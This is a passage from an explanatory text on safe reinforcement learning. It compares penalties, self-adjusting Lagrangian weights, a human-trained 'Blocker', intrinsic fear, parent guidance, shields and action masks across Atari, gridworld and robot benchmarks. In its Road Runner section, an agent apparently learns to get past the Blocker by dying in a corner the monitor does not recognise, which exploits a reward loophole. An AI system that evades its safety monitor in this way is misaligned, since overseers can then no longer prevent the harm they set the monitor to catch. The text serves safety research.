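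The designer can't just make the penalty enormous, though. A severe penalty can stop an agent from finding any reward. Many agents for Atari games also clip each reward to between −1 and 1, so a penalty of 1,000 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

### A penalty that adjusts its own weight

An expected-cost constraint leaves the size of the penalty to an algorithm, which adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ in the Lagrangian, $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$. While $\lambda$ stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary task with reward $r - \lambda C_t$. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the average cost $\hat J_C$ and updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

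$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big\}$$

If the floor at zero never applies, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, show that these updates add up to

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \big(\hat J_C(\pi_j) - d\big)$$

The penalty weight is its starting value, $\lambda_0$, plus a running total of past violations above the limit. In the experiments $\lambda_0$ is 0.001, so the agent begins training with almost no penalty, and the weight can grow only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

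The canal example uses $d = 0.1$ falls per episode, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.5$, with $\lambda$ updated after every 20 episodes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the robot always finds the best route for the current $\lambda$. At first it drives through the water every time, so each update adds $0.5 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.45$ to $\lambda$. The multiplier passes the threshold of 1.71 only at the fourth update, when it reaches 1.80. By then the robot has fallen in 80 times.

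The robot now takes the bridge, and each dry batch lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05. After two such batches $\lambda$ is 1.70, and the robot goes back into the water. One wet batch raises $\lambda$ to 2.15, which keeps the robot on the bridge for nine batches, until $\lambda$ is back at 1.70 and the cycle repeats. One batch in ten is wet, so the average is exactly the 0.1 falls per episode that the designer allowed. With $d = 0$, $\lambda$ would never decrease, and this idealised robot would stay dry after its first 80 falls. A larger step size could reduce those 80 falls to 20, the number in one batch, but not to zero.

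Real agents show the same swings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as apparently simple but prone to serious oscillation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the oscillation to the multiplier's delayed response, which makes the penalty too weak and then too strong, so the agent alternates between violating the constraint and being overcautious. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed adjusting the multiplier with a PID controller, which responds to the current violation and its rate of change as well as the running total of violations.

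Zhang and colleagues measured the share of training episodes in which the total cost exceeded a limit of 25. They compared the standard multiplier and the PID version with their own method, which uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). This engineering technique estimates unexpected changes in the cost and corrects for them as they occur. All the agents in the table learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and the figures are averages over five runs.

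| Task (simulated robot and objective) | Standard multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, press the correct button | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Racecar, reach a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Car, push a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Racecar, push a box | 58% | 71% | 47% |
| Car, drive in a circle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| Ant, walk in a circle | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| Ant, reach a goal | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0% |

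With the standard multiplier, the wheeled robots broke the limit in roughly half to nine-tenths of their training episodes. Individual runs varied widely, and Zhang and colleagues ran the competing methods with default settings, so careful tuning might improve those figures. But the measure is lenient. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the total, as it does by default in Safety Gym, an episode with 25 unsafe steps is still within the limit. The ant's figures may be low partly because a four-legged robot has to learn to walk before it can reach a hazard.

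ADRC reduces violations but allows some by design. It starts with a temporary limit equal to the agent's current cost and gradually tightens it towards the real limit, because enforcing the real limit immediately makes the multiplier overshoot.

A policy that meets the cost limit at the end of training may have exceeded it for much of training. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how far the average cost of four methods rose above the limit during training in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks. In a task where a humanoid robot had to keep below a speed limit, all four methods met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier. The fourth, FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, barely learned the task. In two navigation tasks, every method clearly exceeded the limit. According to Tomilin and colleagues, this happens because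 the agent must discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

Adjusting the penalty weight produces a safe final policy much more often than fixing it. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight, with PPO trained using a fixed penalty, where the cost is subtracted from the reward. Across all tasks and three levels of difficulty, the fixed penalty produced a safe policy in 50 per cent of cases and the adjustable one in 96 per cent. Both reached 88 per cent on the easiest level, but on the hardest the fixed penalty reached 25 per cent and the adjustable one 100 per cent. However, PPO-Lagrangian's policies were cautious, and earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two of the 24 cases. Adjusting the weight is therefore a good way to find a penalty that makes the final policy safe, but the agent commits violations during the search.

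The designer could also start $\lambda$ high. At the canal, any starting value above 1.71 makes the bridge the best route, but a robot that has never fallen in has no data showing this. In an experiment with automated driving, *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) varied PPO-Lagrangian's starting multiplier between 4 and 6. In two of the three training scenarios, the car followed its planned path less well and was not significantly safer. A rapidly growing multiplier also made the policy updates unstable, because it scales them directly. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$. This keeps the updates moderate, but at $\lambda = 100$ the task reward has a weight of only 1/101, so the agent learns about little except the cost.

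## What happened when penalties and blocking were compared in Atari games?

Saunders and colleagues compared penalising unsafe actions with blocking them in three Atari games, early home video games that an agent can learn to play from the screen image. These games cause no real harm, and researchers usually let their agents die millions of times while learning, so Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe.

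| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Learning algorithm | What happens after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (table tennis) | The agent's paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | A3C | The paddle moves up |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Double DQN | The agent makes the same move without firing |
| Road Runner (a chase) | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | A3C | The agent has to choose again |

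A3C is a policy-gradient method that updates its network from the latest steps, 20 at a time in this study, and then discards them. Double DQN is a version of deep Q-learning (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. It keeps a replay buffer of past steps, a million in this study, and trains on random samples from it.

A person watching the screen can prevent any of these catastrophes at the last moment, for instance by moving the paddle up just before it reaches the zone. Saunders and colleagues chose them for that reason, so that the overseer would need no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would be much harder to block, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

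William Saunders and Girish Sastry, who co-wrote the paper, were the human overseers. For the first 4.5 hours of training, an overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the overseer replaced its action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The team then paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict which actions the human would block.

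The Blocker scores each action and stops any that score above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless move, so the team could start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent could learn the game. The Blocker then oversaw the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

As with the blocked agent, a human at first blocked and penalised the comparison agent's catastrophic actions. After that, the comparison agent received only the penalty. Because its first penalties came without an accident, the experiment is a poor test of whether a penalised agent needs an accident to learn, though it does test well whether penalties keep an agent safe once it has learned what to avoid. The blocked agent also received a penalty for every blocked attempt, so no agent in the study learned from blocking alone.

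### Results in the three games

An agent with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, blocking cut deaths from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000, which still means about 1,000 deaths over 10 million frames.

The penalised agents mostly learned to avoid catastrophes, but their catastrophe rate did not seem to be heading for zero in any of the games. Saunders and colleagues published a shorter version of the study in 2018, without the Road Runner results, and its plots give an idea of the total number of catastrophes. The scale ends at 80 catastrophes for Pong, after about 16 million frames, and at 180,000 for Space Invaders, after only 7 million.

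The size of the penalty probably explains much of this difference. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best return the agents achieved in an episode, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The Space Invaders agent's rewards were clipped to +1 or −1. The penalty for hitting a barrier was therefore no larger than the reward for hitting one alien, and an agent that fired through its own barriers could easily gain more reward than it lost. The agent also kept choosing a random action on 1 per cent of its steps until the end of training. Its results are therefore weak evidence against penalties in general. Pong is the fairest comparison of the three, because the penalty was more than large enough and the agent still kept entering the zone.

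Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, though it could have, because a blocked action doesn't have its normal effect. The blocked agents seemed to improve faster than the penalised ones and earned much more reward. But the plotted reward evidently includes the penalties, since the scale for Space Invaders in the 2018 version runs from −400 to 0 and the game has no negative scores. Part of the gap may therefore reflect penalties for catastrophes rather than slower learning.

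In Pong, the Blocker also stopped every catastrophe for agents that were not used to train it, and all of them still mastered the game. These were A3C agents with other networks and settings, a Double DQN agent, and an A3C agent previously rewarded for entering the zone.

### How an agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1. This gives a learning agent a reason to die, because it can earn more by repeating that part than by playing Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

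An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another form. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably didn't recognise the danger because this position looks different from the rest of the game. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

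The agent tried variations at random, and reward reinforced whichever one got past the Blocker, so training amounted to a search for the Blocker's mistakes. The agent could do this without knowing that the Blocker existed. An agent with no incentive to die would probably have found this gap later, if at all.

The team spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which lowered the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. So human labelling errors had caused some of the Blocker's mistakes, even though the labellers had designed the experiment and knew exactly what counted as a catastrophe. Overseers without that knowledge would probably make more errors.

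Nobody seems to have repeated the Atari comparison, but Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried the Blocker in two small gridworlds in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*. A human blocked unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps, and a Blocker trained on those decisions then took over. The researchers ended human blocking before the Blocker was fully accurate so that differences between the methods would show.

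| Catastrophes during training | 4-by-4 grid with a fire | Island surrounded by water |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no Blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Policy gradient with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Learned model, no Blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Learned model with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

In the last two rows, the agent first learned to predict the effects of its moves and used the predictions to plan. A policy-gradient agent then started its training with good routes from this phase.

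The island results show that a Blocker can score well on a test set and still fail to prevent catastrophes. A Blocker trained on the policy-gradient agent's moves caught 96 per cent of the unsafe moves in its test set, yet the number of catastrophes fell by only a sixth. The Blocker trained on the planning agent's moves caught every unsafe move in its test set, yet 22 catastrophes still happened. This is probably because the test set came from the period when the human was watching, and the agent later got into situations that neither the human nor the Blocker had seen.

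### Why did the penalised agent keep making the same mistake?

Saunders and colleagues attribute the penalised agent's repeated mistakes in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets something it learned when its newer training data no longer include it. Lipton and colleagues had already argued that forgetting can undo what an agent learns from penalties. They call this problem a Sisyphean curse, after the figure in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill forever.

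They argue that an agent has some accidents and learns a policy that avoids them. Because the new policy is safe, its data contain almost no accidents. Further training on those data changes the network, and nothing in the data prevents it from drifting back to an unsafe policy. The agent then has more accidents, learns from them, and the cycle repeats.

An agent that keeps a separate value for each state and action doesn't have this problem. In the simplified canal example, the value of going east stays at −0.1 after the first fall until the robot goes east again. With a neural network, though, an update after a move north can also change the value of going east.

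A replay buffer delays the forgetting. Suppose the robot's buffer holds a million steps, 100 of them falls, and the robot trains on random batches of 32. A batch then includes a fall about once in every 310 updates. After another million steps without a fall, the buffer contains no falls. Even if the buffer kept every step, after 100 million steps a batch would include one of those 100 falls only about once in every 31,000 updates.

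Saunders and colleagues tested for forgetting in Pong by counting how often the blocked agent tried to enter the zone. The Blocker stopped these attempts, but they show what the agent would have done without it. The team compared an agent that was still learning with one whose learning rate they had set to zero, and the normal softmax policy with one that always takes the most probable action.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
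|---|---|---|
| Random choice according to the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning on, the rate was more than six times higher in the second row than in the first, at about one attempt in 13 episodes. Switching learning off lowered the rate in both rows. If random choice had been the main cause, the second row would have lower numbers than the first in both columns. Perhaps an update occasionally made the bad move the network's first choice, and the agent then repeated it whenever the same situation came up.

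The team also measured the probability that the network gave to a catastrophic action. This probability kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3 long after the agent had mastered Pong. A designer who wants a safe finished policy could stop the learning when the probability is low, but a network frozen near 0.3 would keep trying to enter the zone. Stopping doesn't help if the agent has to keep learning. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), an interview about the study, Saunders applies the argument to a self-driving car penalised for running people over. He says there would be no limit to how many people it ran over during training, though in practice somebody would stop it after the first, if not sooner.

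The Pong test is strong evidence that continued learning causes the attempts, but it doesn't establish that the cause is a lack of recent accidents in the data. Networks can also change their behaviour much faster than this explanation requires. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single update changes the preferred action in about 10 per cent of all states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that each update is meant to improve the network's output for the states in one batch, but also changes its output for other states. So an agent could start favouring a catastrophic action soon after receiving a penalty for it.

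To separate the two explanations, one can keep old accidents in the training data and see whether the agent stops repeating them. Lipton and colleagues tried something close to this on their own test problems by training a DQN on past failures more often than random sampling would. They report only briefly that it did no better than an ordinary DQN, but this suggests that missing examples are not the whole explanation.

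### Later evidence on forgetting

In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020), Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues studied whether learning one part of a game damages what a network has learned about another part. They copied agents that had stopped improving. Each copy started every episode where the original had got stuck, so it could learn the later part of the game without damaging the original's play in the earlier part.

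With Rainbow, a widely used DQN-type agent, the copies improved the score by a median of 25 per cent across the Atari games. Doubling the original agent's training time improved it by only 3.3 per cent, and doubling its network's capacity by 7.4 per cent. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with many rooms, a Rainbow agent with an added bonus for exploring got stuck at around 6,600 points, and its copy reached 14,500. The original had already been past the sticking point and had that experience in its replay buffer, but it couldn't learn from it without playing worse earlier in the game.

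Pong was an exception. When Fedus and colleagues trained the network on one stretch of the game, its predictions for the other stretches usually improved too. This doesn't necessarily contradict Saunders and colleagues' result. Fedus and colleagues divided the game by score, and Pong looks much the same at 3 points as at 10, whereas the catastrophe zone is a part of the screen that a well-trained agent rarely visits. The agents in the Fedus study also had replay buffers, unlike the A3C agent in the earlier study.

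A test on a different task suggests that the replay buffer matters a great deal. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught agents to park a simulated car in four kinds of parking space in turn, with 500,000 steps for each. PPO, which like A3C discards its data after each update, lost most of its ability to park in perpendicular spaces soon after the second task began. So did Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of the environment. SAC, which has a million-step replay buffer, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, by which time newer data had begun to replace data from the first task.

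When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks throughout training, all three algorithms learned them about as well as they had learned each task separately, so the networks had enough capacity for all four. The team also tried elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for forgetting that discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. It helped PPO only a little, reducing the average loss of performance on earlier tasks from 0.90 to 0.76 at best.

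The results fit the replay-buffer argument of Lipton and colleagues well, although the experiment did not use penalties to teach an agent to avoid harm, and a change of task is more abrupt than the gradual disappearance of accidents from an agent's data. A replay buffer preserves what an agent has learned for as long as it contains the data the agent learned from.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues showed the forgetting problem in a very simple environment called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right. The player's position $s$ is between 0 and 1, and the reward at each turn is $s$. Each action moves the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise. A player who goes past either end falls off, which ends the episode.

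The solution is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. A DQN quickly finds a policy close to this, but with further training it alternates between the good policy and one that always goes right, and its rate of falls settles at a constant level. The same happened in Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An on-policy variant, which learns from the actions its current policy would take, didn't solve the problem either.

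Their remedy, intrinsic fear, uses the fear model already described. If $d(s')$ is the danger that the model estimates for state $s'$, the target for the Q-learning update becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \beta\, d(s')$$

where the fear factor $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $s'$ is itself a catastrophe, the episode ends and the target is $r - \beta$. In Adventure Seeker $\beta$ was 40, so a state with an estimated danger of only 0.1 cost the agent 4, more than it could earn in three turns.

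The fear model resists forgetting because half of every training batch consists of states from just before a catastrophe, even if the last one happened a million steps ago. The Q-network may still forget, but the fear model continues to penalise the agent for approaching danger.

The results depended on the fear radius, which is the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous. In Cart-Pole, an ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With a short fear radius, some agents had only a few hundred over millions of steps, but others failed because their fear models predicted high danger only for the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore raised the radius to 20. Since early episodes lasted fewer than 20 steps, every state initially counted as dangerous, so they increased the fear factor gradually over the first million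 steps.

With these settings, agents with intrinsic fear did far better than ordinary DQNs in both environments, and in Adventure Seeker none of them fell after the first 14 episodes. On the evidence of these two problems, a penalty can produce lasting safety if the agent keeps a good record of its accidents.

The results for Seaquest, with a fear factor of 0.5, were less encouraging. Agents with intrinsic fear earned much more reward than ordinary DQNs but had about as many catastrophes. They appeared to have fewer catastrophes early in training and then to accept more in exchange for a higher score. This looks more like the result of too small a penalty than of forgetting, but with only three runs it's hard to be sure.

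Lipton and colleagues argue that an accurate fear model shouldn't change the best policy if that policy stays away from danger, because the penalty then lowers the return only of policies that go near it. This condition fails in their example of a robot barber, which earns more reward for a closer shave and so does best with the blade just short of a cut. A fear model that penalised every state close to a cut would probably make the robot shave badly. They also warn that the method may fail if a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state, because there is then no approach to danger for the model to detect.

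The Blocker avoids forgetting in a simpler way, because its training ends and its parameters stay fixed once the human hands over to it. If the agent forgets that an action is bad and tries it again, the Blocker stops it. But this also means the Blocker can't learn from its own mistakes. Somebody has to improve its training data and retrain it, as the team did in Road Runner by correcting the labels.

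### How much human time does a Blocker need?

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time with the formula

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a human needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the human has to watch for each such attempt. In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and 120 attempts were enough to train the Blocker:

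$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The human needed so little time because an untrained agent constantly tries to enter the zone. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid it, and tried to enter in only about one observation in 100,000. If the human had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. The safer the agent is at the start, the longer a human has to watch it to train the Blocker.

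The human's own penalties can keep the agent from attempting the unsafe actions the human needs as examples. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After a human had blocked it a few times from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed in the corner beyond that barrier, where it never got a penalty. The human then couldn't collect examples of it shooting the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for those examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

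Even so, the Blocker saved a lot of work. In the 2018 version, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours. Overseeing the entire training run of 5 million frames would have taken an estimated 125 hours. (The agent made one decision for every four frames, so the human would have had to check 1.25 million decisions.)

In harder games, the human labour of oversight could become impractical. For example, if walking off a ledge in Montezuma's Revenge counts as a catastrophe, a human may have to watch for 100 million frames before the agent has reached every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would take a year or more. At the 0.8 seconds per observation recorded in Pong, it would take about two and a half years. In all three games they tested, however, the catastrophes were possible from the start.

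Lowering the terms in the formula could reduce the human's work. A Blocker that learns from fewer examples lowers $N_{\text{cat}}$. An agent that deliberately seeks out catastrophes early in training lowers $\rho$, which does no harm while a human blocks every attempt. The human could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, but a program would then have to recognise every new kind of danger in time to call the human back or block the action itself. Missing even one could allow a catastrophe. Automatic shields for Atari games avoid the human labelling, but they need another source of knowledge about the danger.

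None of these savings helps if the human responds too slowly. Saunders and colleagues doubt that a human can label an observation in less than 0.1 seconds, which rules out tasks that are inherently fast. Researchers can run a computer task in slow motion, at the risk of making the agent's learning impractically slow, but they can't slow down traffic. Saunders points out in *Q&A with William Saunders* that even the safety driver in a self-driving car can find it difficult to notice a problem and intervene in time.

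## What do gridworlds and grid-based games show?

Gridworlds are small enough that a program can replace the slow human overseer of the Atari comparison, and researchers can repeat a training run a thousand times and count every accident. The agent occupies one cell of a grid and moves to a neighbouring cell at each step, like the delivery robot at the canal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of these worlds, each built around one safety problem. Leike and colleagues regard them as minimal checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one.

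### Help before the fall or after it

In the gridworld for safe exploration, an agent on an island has to reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water. Leike and colleagues want it to avoid the water while it is learning as well as afterwards. The island measures eight cells by six, and stepping into the water ends the episode, according to *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025). The reward equals the safety measure, as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, whereas in several of the other gridworlds the reward leaves out something the designer cares about. An agent that maximises its reward on the island is therefore safe, and the difficulty is keeping it out of the water before it has learned to do so.

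Frye and Feige (2019) used the island to compare four agents in *PARENTING*. Each agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for staying on land and −1 for falling into the water. They trained each agent from scratch 1,000 times and counted how often it died before it learned the best policy. The table gives the averages and standard deviations of these counts.

| Agent | Deaths | Questions before a move | Comparisons after a move |
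|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with the penalty | 2300 ± 700 | none | none |
| Learning from preferences | 47 ± 14 | none | 51 ± 13 |
| Preferences and some guidance | 15 ± 7 | 25 ± 5 | 6 ± 5 |
| Preferences and cautious guidance | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 49 ± 8 | 0 |

Only the first agent learned from the reward. The other three learned from a "parent", which compared pairs of moves. The second agent recorded some of its moves and later showed the parent two different moves from the same cell. If the parent preferred move $a$ to move $b$, training reduced

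$$-\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s) + \pi(b \mid s)}$$

which makes $a$ more likely relative to $b$. At the canal, a single comparison of north with east would move the policy towards the bridge. But the parent saw only recordings, so the robot might already have been in the water.

Deaths fell from 2300 to 47 because the second agent learned in a different way. Blocking played no part, since nobody stopped either agent from falling in. The parent already knew a safe policy and judged each move by the total reward it would lead to under that policy. The agent could therefore learn something about the route to the goal from a single answer, whereas the penalised agent first had to find the goal by chance. The second agent also updated its network after every step, while the penalised agent apparently did so only once every 16 episodes. If nearly all the penalised agent's episodes ended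 in the water, 2300 deaths correspond to only about 150 updates. A better algorithm might learn from the same penalty with fewer deaths, although Frye and Feige note that Leike and colleagues got roughly comparable results with more modern algorithms.

Intervention explains the later gaps in the table. Before each step, the third and fourth agents looked at the four neighbouring cells and counted how many times, $f$, they had already asked the parent in the same surroundings. They asked with probability $p^f$, so they always asked in surroundings where they had never asked before. Each time an agent asked, it proposed two moves, and the parent either chose one or rejected both and made it propose again. With $p = 0.5$, the agent asked half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two, and it died 15 times on average. With $p = 0.99$, it still asked 90 per cent of the time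 after ten questions, and in a typical run it died once or not at all.

The second and fourth agents make the best comparison, because the parent answered about 50 questions for each. The parent's help prevented nearly all the deaths when it came before the move instead of after it.

However, the parent was a program that calculated the value of every move exactly, so it never made a mistake. Frye and Feige say that more realistic tests should drop this assumption. A parent that answered wrongly 2 per cent of the time would make about one mistake per run with the cautious agent, and one mistake could more than double the agent's deaths. The network's design also helped, because part of it took only the four neighbouring cells as input. An answer about water to the east therefore applied wherever the surroundings looked the same.

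A penalised agent can benefit from this kind of similarity too. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on versions of the island with different coastlines, starting points and goals. A DQN given each cell's distance from the water learned to assign low Q-values to risky cells and found the best policy. Without that information, the penalty discouraged exploration and the agent settled for a worse policy. The distance helps because the agent can use it to recognise similar cells before it has fallen from all of them. But a designer who can supply that distance could also use it to block the last step into the water.

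### Shields that estimate risk

A mask at the canal needs only a map of the water, provided that the robot's wheels never slip. If they do, the shield has to estimate how likely each move is to end in an accident. In the lava gridworld from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, where the unshielded agent kept slipping into the lava throughout training, slippery tiles push the agent north or south with probability 0.1. Before training starts, the software uses a complete model of the grid to calculate

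$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the move leads to $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of ever ending in the lava from there, if the agent is as careful as possible from then on. The shield allows a move only if its risk is no higher than a threshold $\delta$.

The experiment used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. If a single slip from a tile ends in the lava, every move from that tile carries a risk of at least 0.1, so both shields block the move onto it. If it takes two slips in a row to reach the lava, the risk is about $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, which the looser shield may allow and the stricter one doesn't. The shield thus keeps the agent at a distance from the lava. Over five runs with each threshold, the shielded agents earned a high reward early in training and had few violations. They still had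 some because a threshold above zero permits some risk at each step.

In a second gridworld, an adversary patrols a fixed route. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for every step. Here the shield's threshold was 0, and it assumed that the adversary would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the adversary kept catching it until the end of training. The penalised agent therefore failed to learn either its task or safety in this gridworld, whereas in the lava gridworld it had at least learned its task. Both shields had an unusual advantage, though, because the software generates the model from the gridworld's own definition, so the model matches the world exactly.

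Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, compared a shield with both a fixed penalty and a penalty weight that adjusts itself. Their agent drives through LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, and earns 1 for reaching its destination. A violation ends the episode. In half the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians occupy the shortest route. The agent chooses among four options, each of which takes it to the next intersection in one direction. If $\Pi(o \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses option $o$, the shield changes this to

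$$\Pi^+(o \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}$$

When every safety estimate is 0 or 1, this is the same formula as for a mask. An estimate in between reduces an option's weight without removing the option. If the shield gives an option a 2 per cent chance of being safe, it keeps a fiftieth of its original weight, so an agent that strongly prefers it may still choose it.

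On the smaller map, the agent has a 30 per cent chance at every step of having to repeat its previous move, like a car that can't stop immediately. All the methods learned to reach the destination. The shielded agent had 99 per cent fewer violations than an agent with a fixed penalty when the shield learned its safety estimates beforehand, and 79 per cent fewer when it learned them during training. The team had selected the size of the fixed penalty from values between 0.1 and 1. The self-adjusting penalty gave almost the same reductions, 99 and 80 per cent. A shield that checked only one step ahead did much worse than one that checked whole options, because braking is often too late once the agent is next to a pedestrian.

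On the larger map, where the safe route includes a long detour around a military zone, only the shielded agents reached the destination safely. The agent with the fixed penalty had few violations but did not learn to reach the destination. The agent with the self-adjusting penalty did learn to reach it, but had about six times as many violations as the agent whose shield learned during training.

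The 79 per cent figure is probably fairer than the 99 per cent. The shield starts with correct rules and perfect sensors that show whether the next cell is dangerous, but it has to learn from the agent's movements whether a whole option is safe. If somebody collects those movements in the real city before training, the agent may also have accidents then, which are apparently not counted in the 99 per cent.

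### When almost every action is invalid

In the strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used, called µRTS, the problem is wasted moves instead of accidents. They first show what a mask does to a policy-gradient update. Suppose there are four actions, each with a score of 1 and therefore a probability of 0.25. The agent takes the first and gets a reward of 1. Apart from the learning rate, the scores change by

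$$(0.75,\; -0.25,\; -0.25,\; -0.25)$$

If the third action is masked, each of the others has a probability of one third, and the changes are

$$(0.67,\; -0.33,\; 0,\; -0.33)$$

The update doesn't change the masked action's score. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting gradient is correct for the masked policy, because the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. So the agent learns normally about the actions it may take, but this update doesn't teach it to avoid the masked one.

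In the experiment, an agent had to harvest resources with a worker. It got a reward of 1 for each harvest and each delivery to its base, and each game lasted up to 200 steps. An action has eight parts, such as which unit should act and what it should do, which gives about 3 billion combinations on a 24-by-24 map. The mask covered only the choice of unit and of attack target, so the masked agent could still make some invalid moves. Agents without the mask received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid move. All agents trained for 500,000 steps with PPO, and the table gives their average return at the end of training, over four runs.

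| Map | Mask | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 eventually worked as well as the mask, but the agent needed 14 per cent of its training to solve the task, compared with 9 per cent with the mask. With a penalty of 1 on the same map, the agent ended up earning no reward. On the larger maps, no penalty setting worked nearly as well as the mask.

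On the largest map, an agent that picks at random has only a 2 in 576 chance of selecting a usable unit, so it makes about 199 invalid moves in a 200-step game. A penalty of 1 per invalid move therefore lowers its return by about 199 points, five times the most it could gain by harvesting. A large penalty does so much damage because the quickest way for the agent to improve its return is to stop making invalid moves.

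In all but one of the settings with a penalty, the agents had practically stopped selecting invalid units by the end of training. But on the three larger maps, and with a penalty of 1 on the smallest, they harvested almost nothing. They probably settled on something harmless, such as leaving a valid unit idle. On the largest map, all the penalised agents found their first reward within 2 per cent of their training, or fewer than 10,000 steps, compared with about 350 steps for the masked agent. They seem to have found later rewards too rarely to learn from them, though Huang and Ontañón say that penalised agents sometimes struggle to find even the first.

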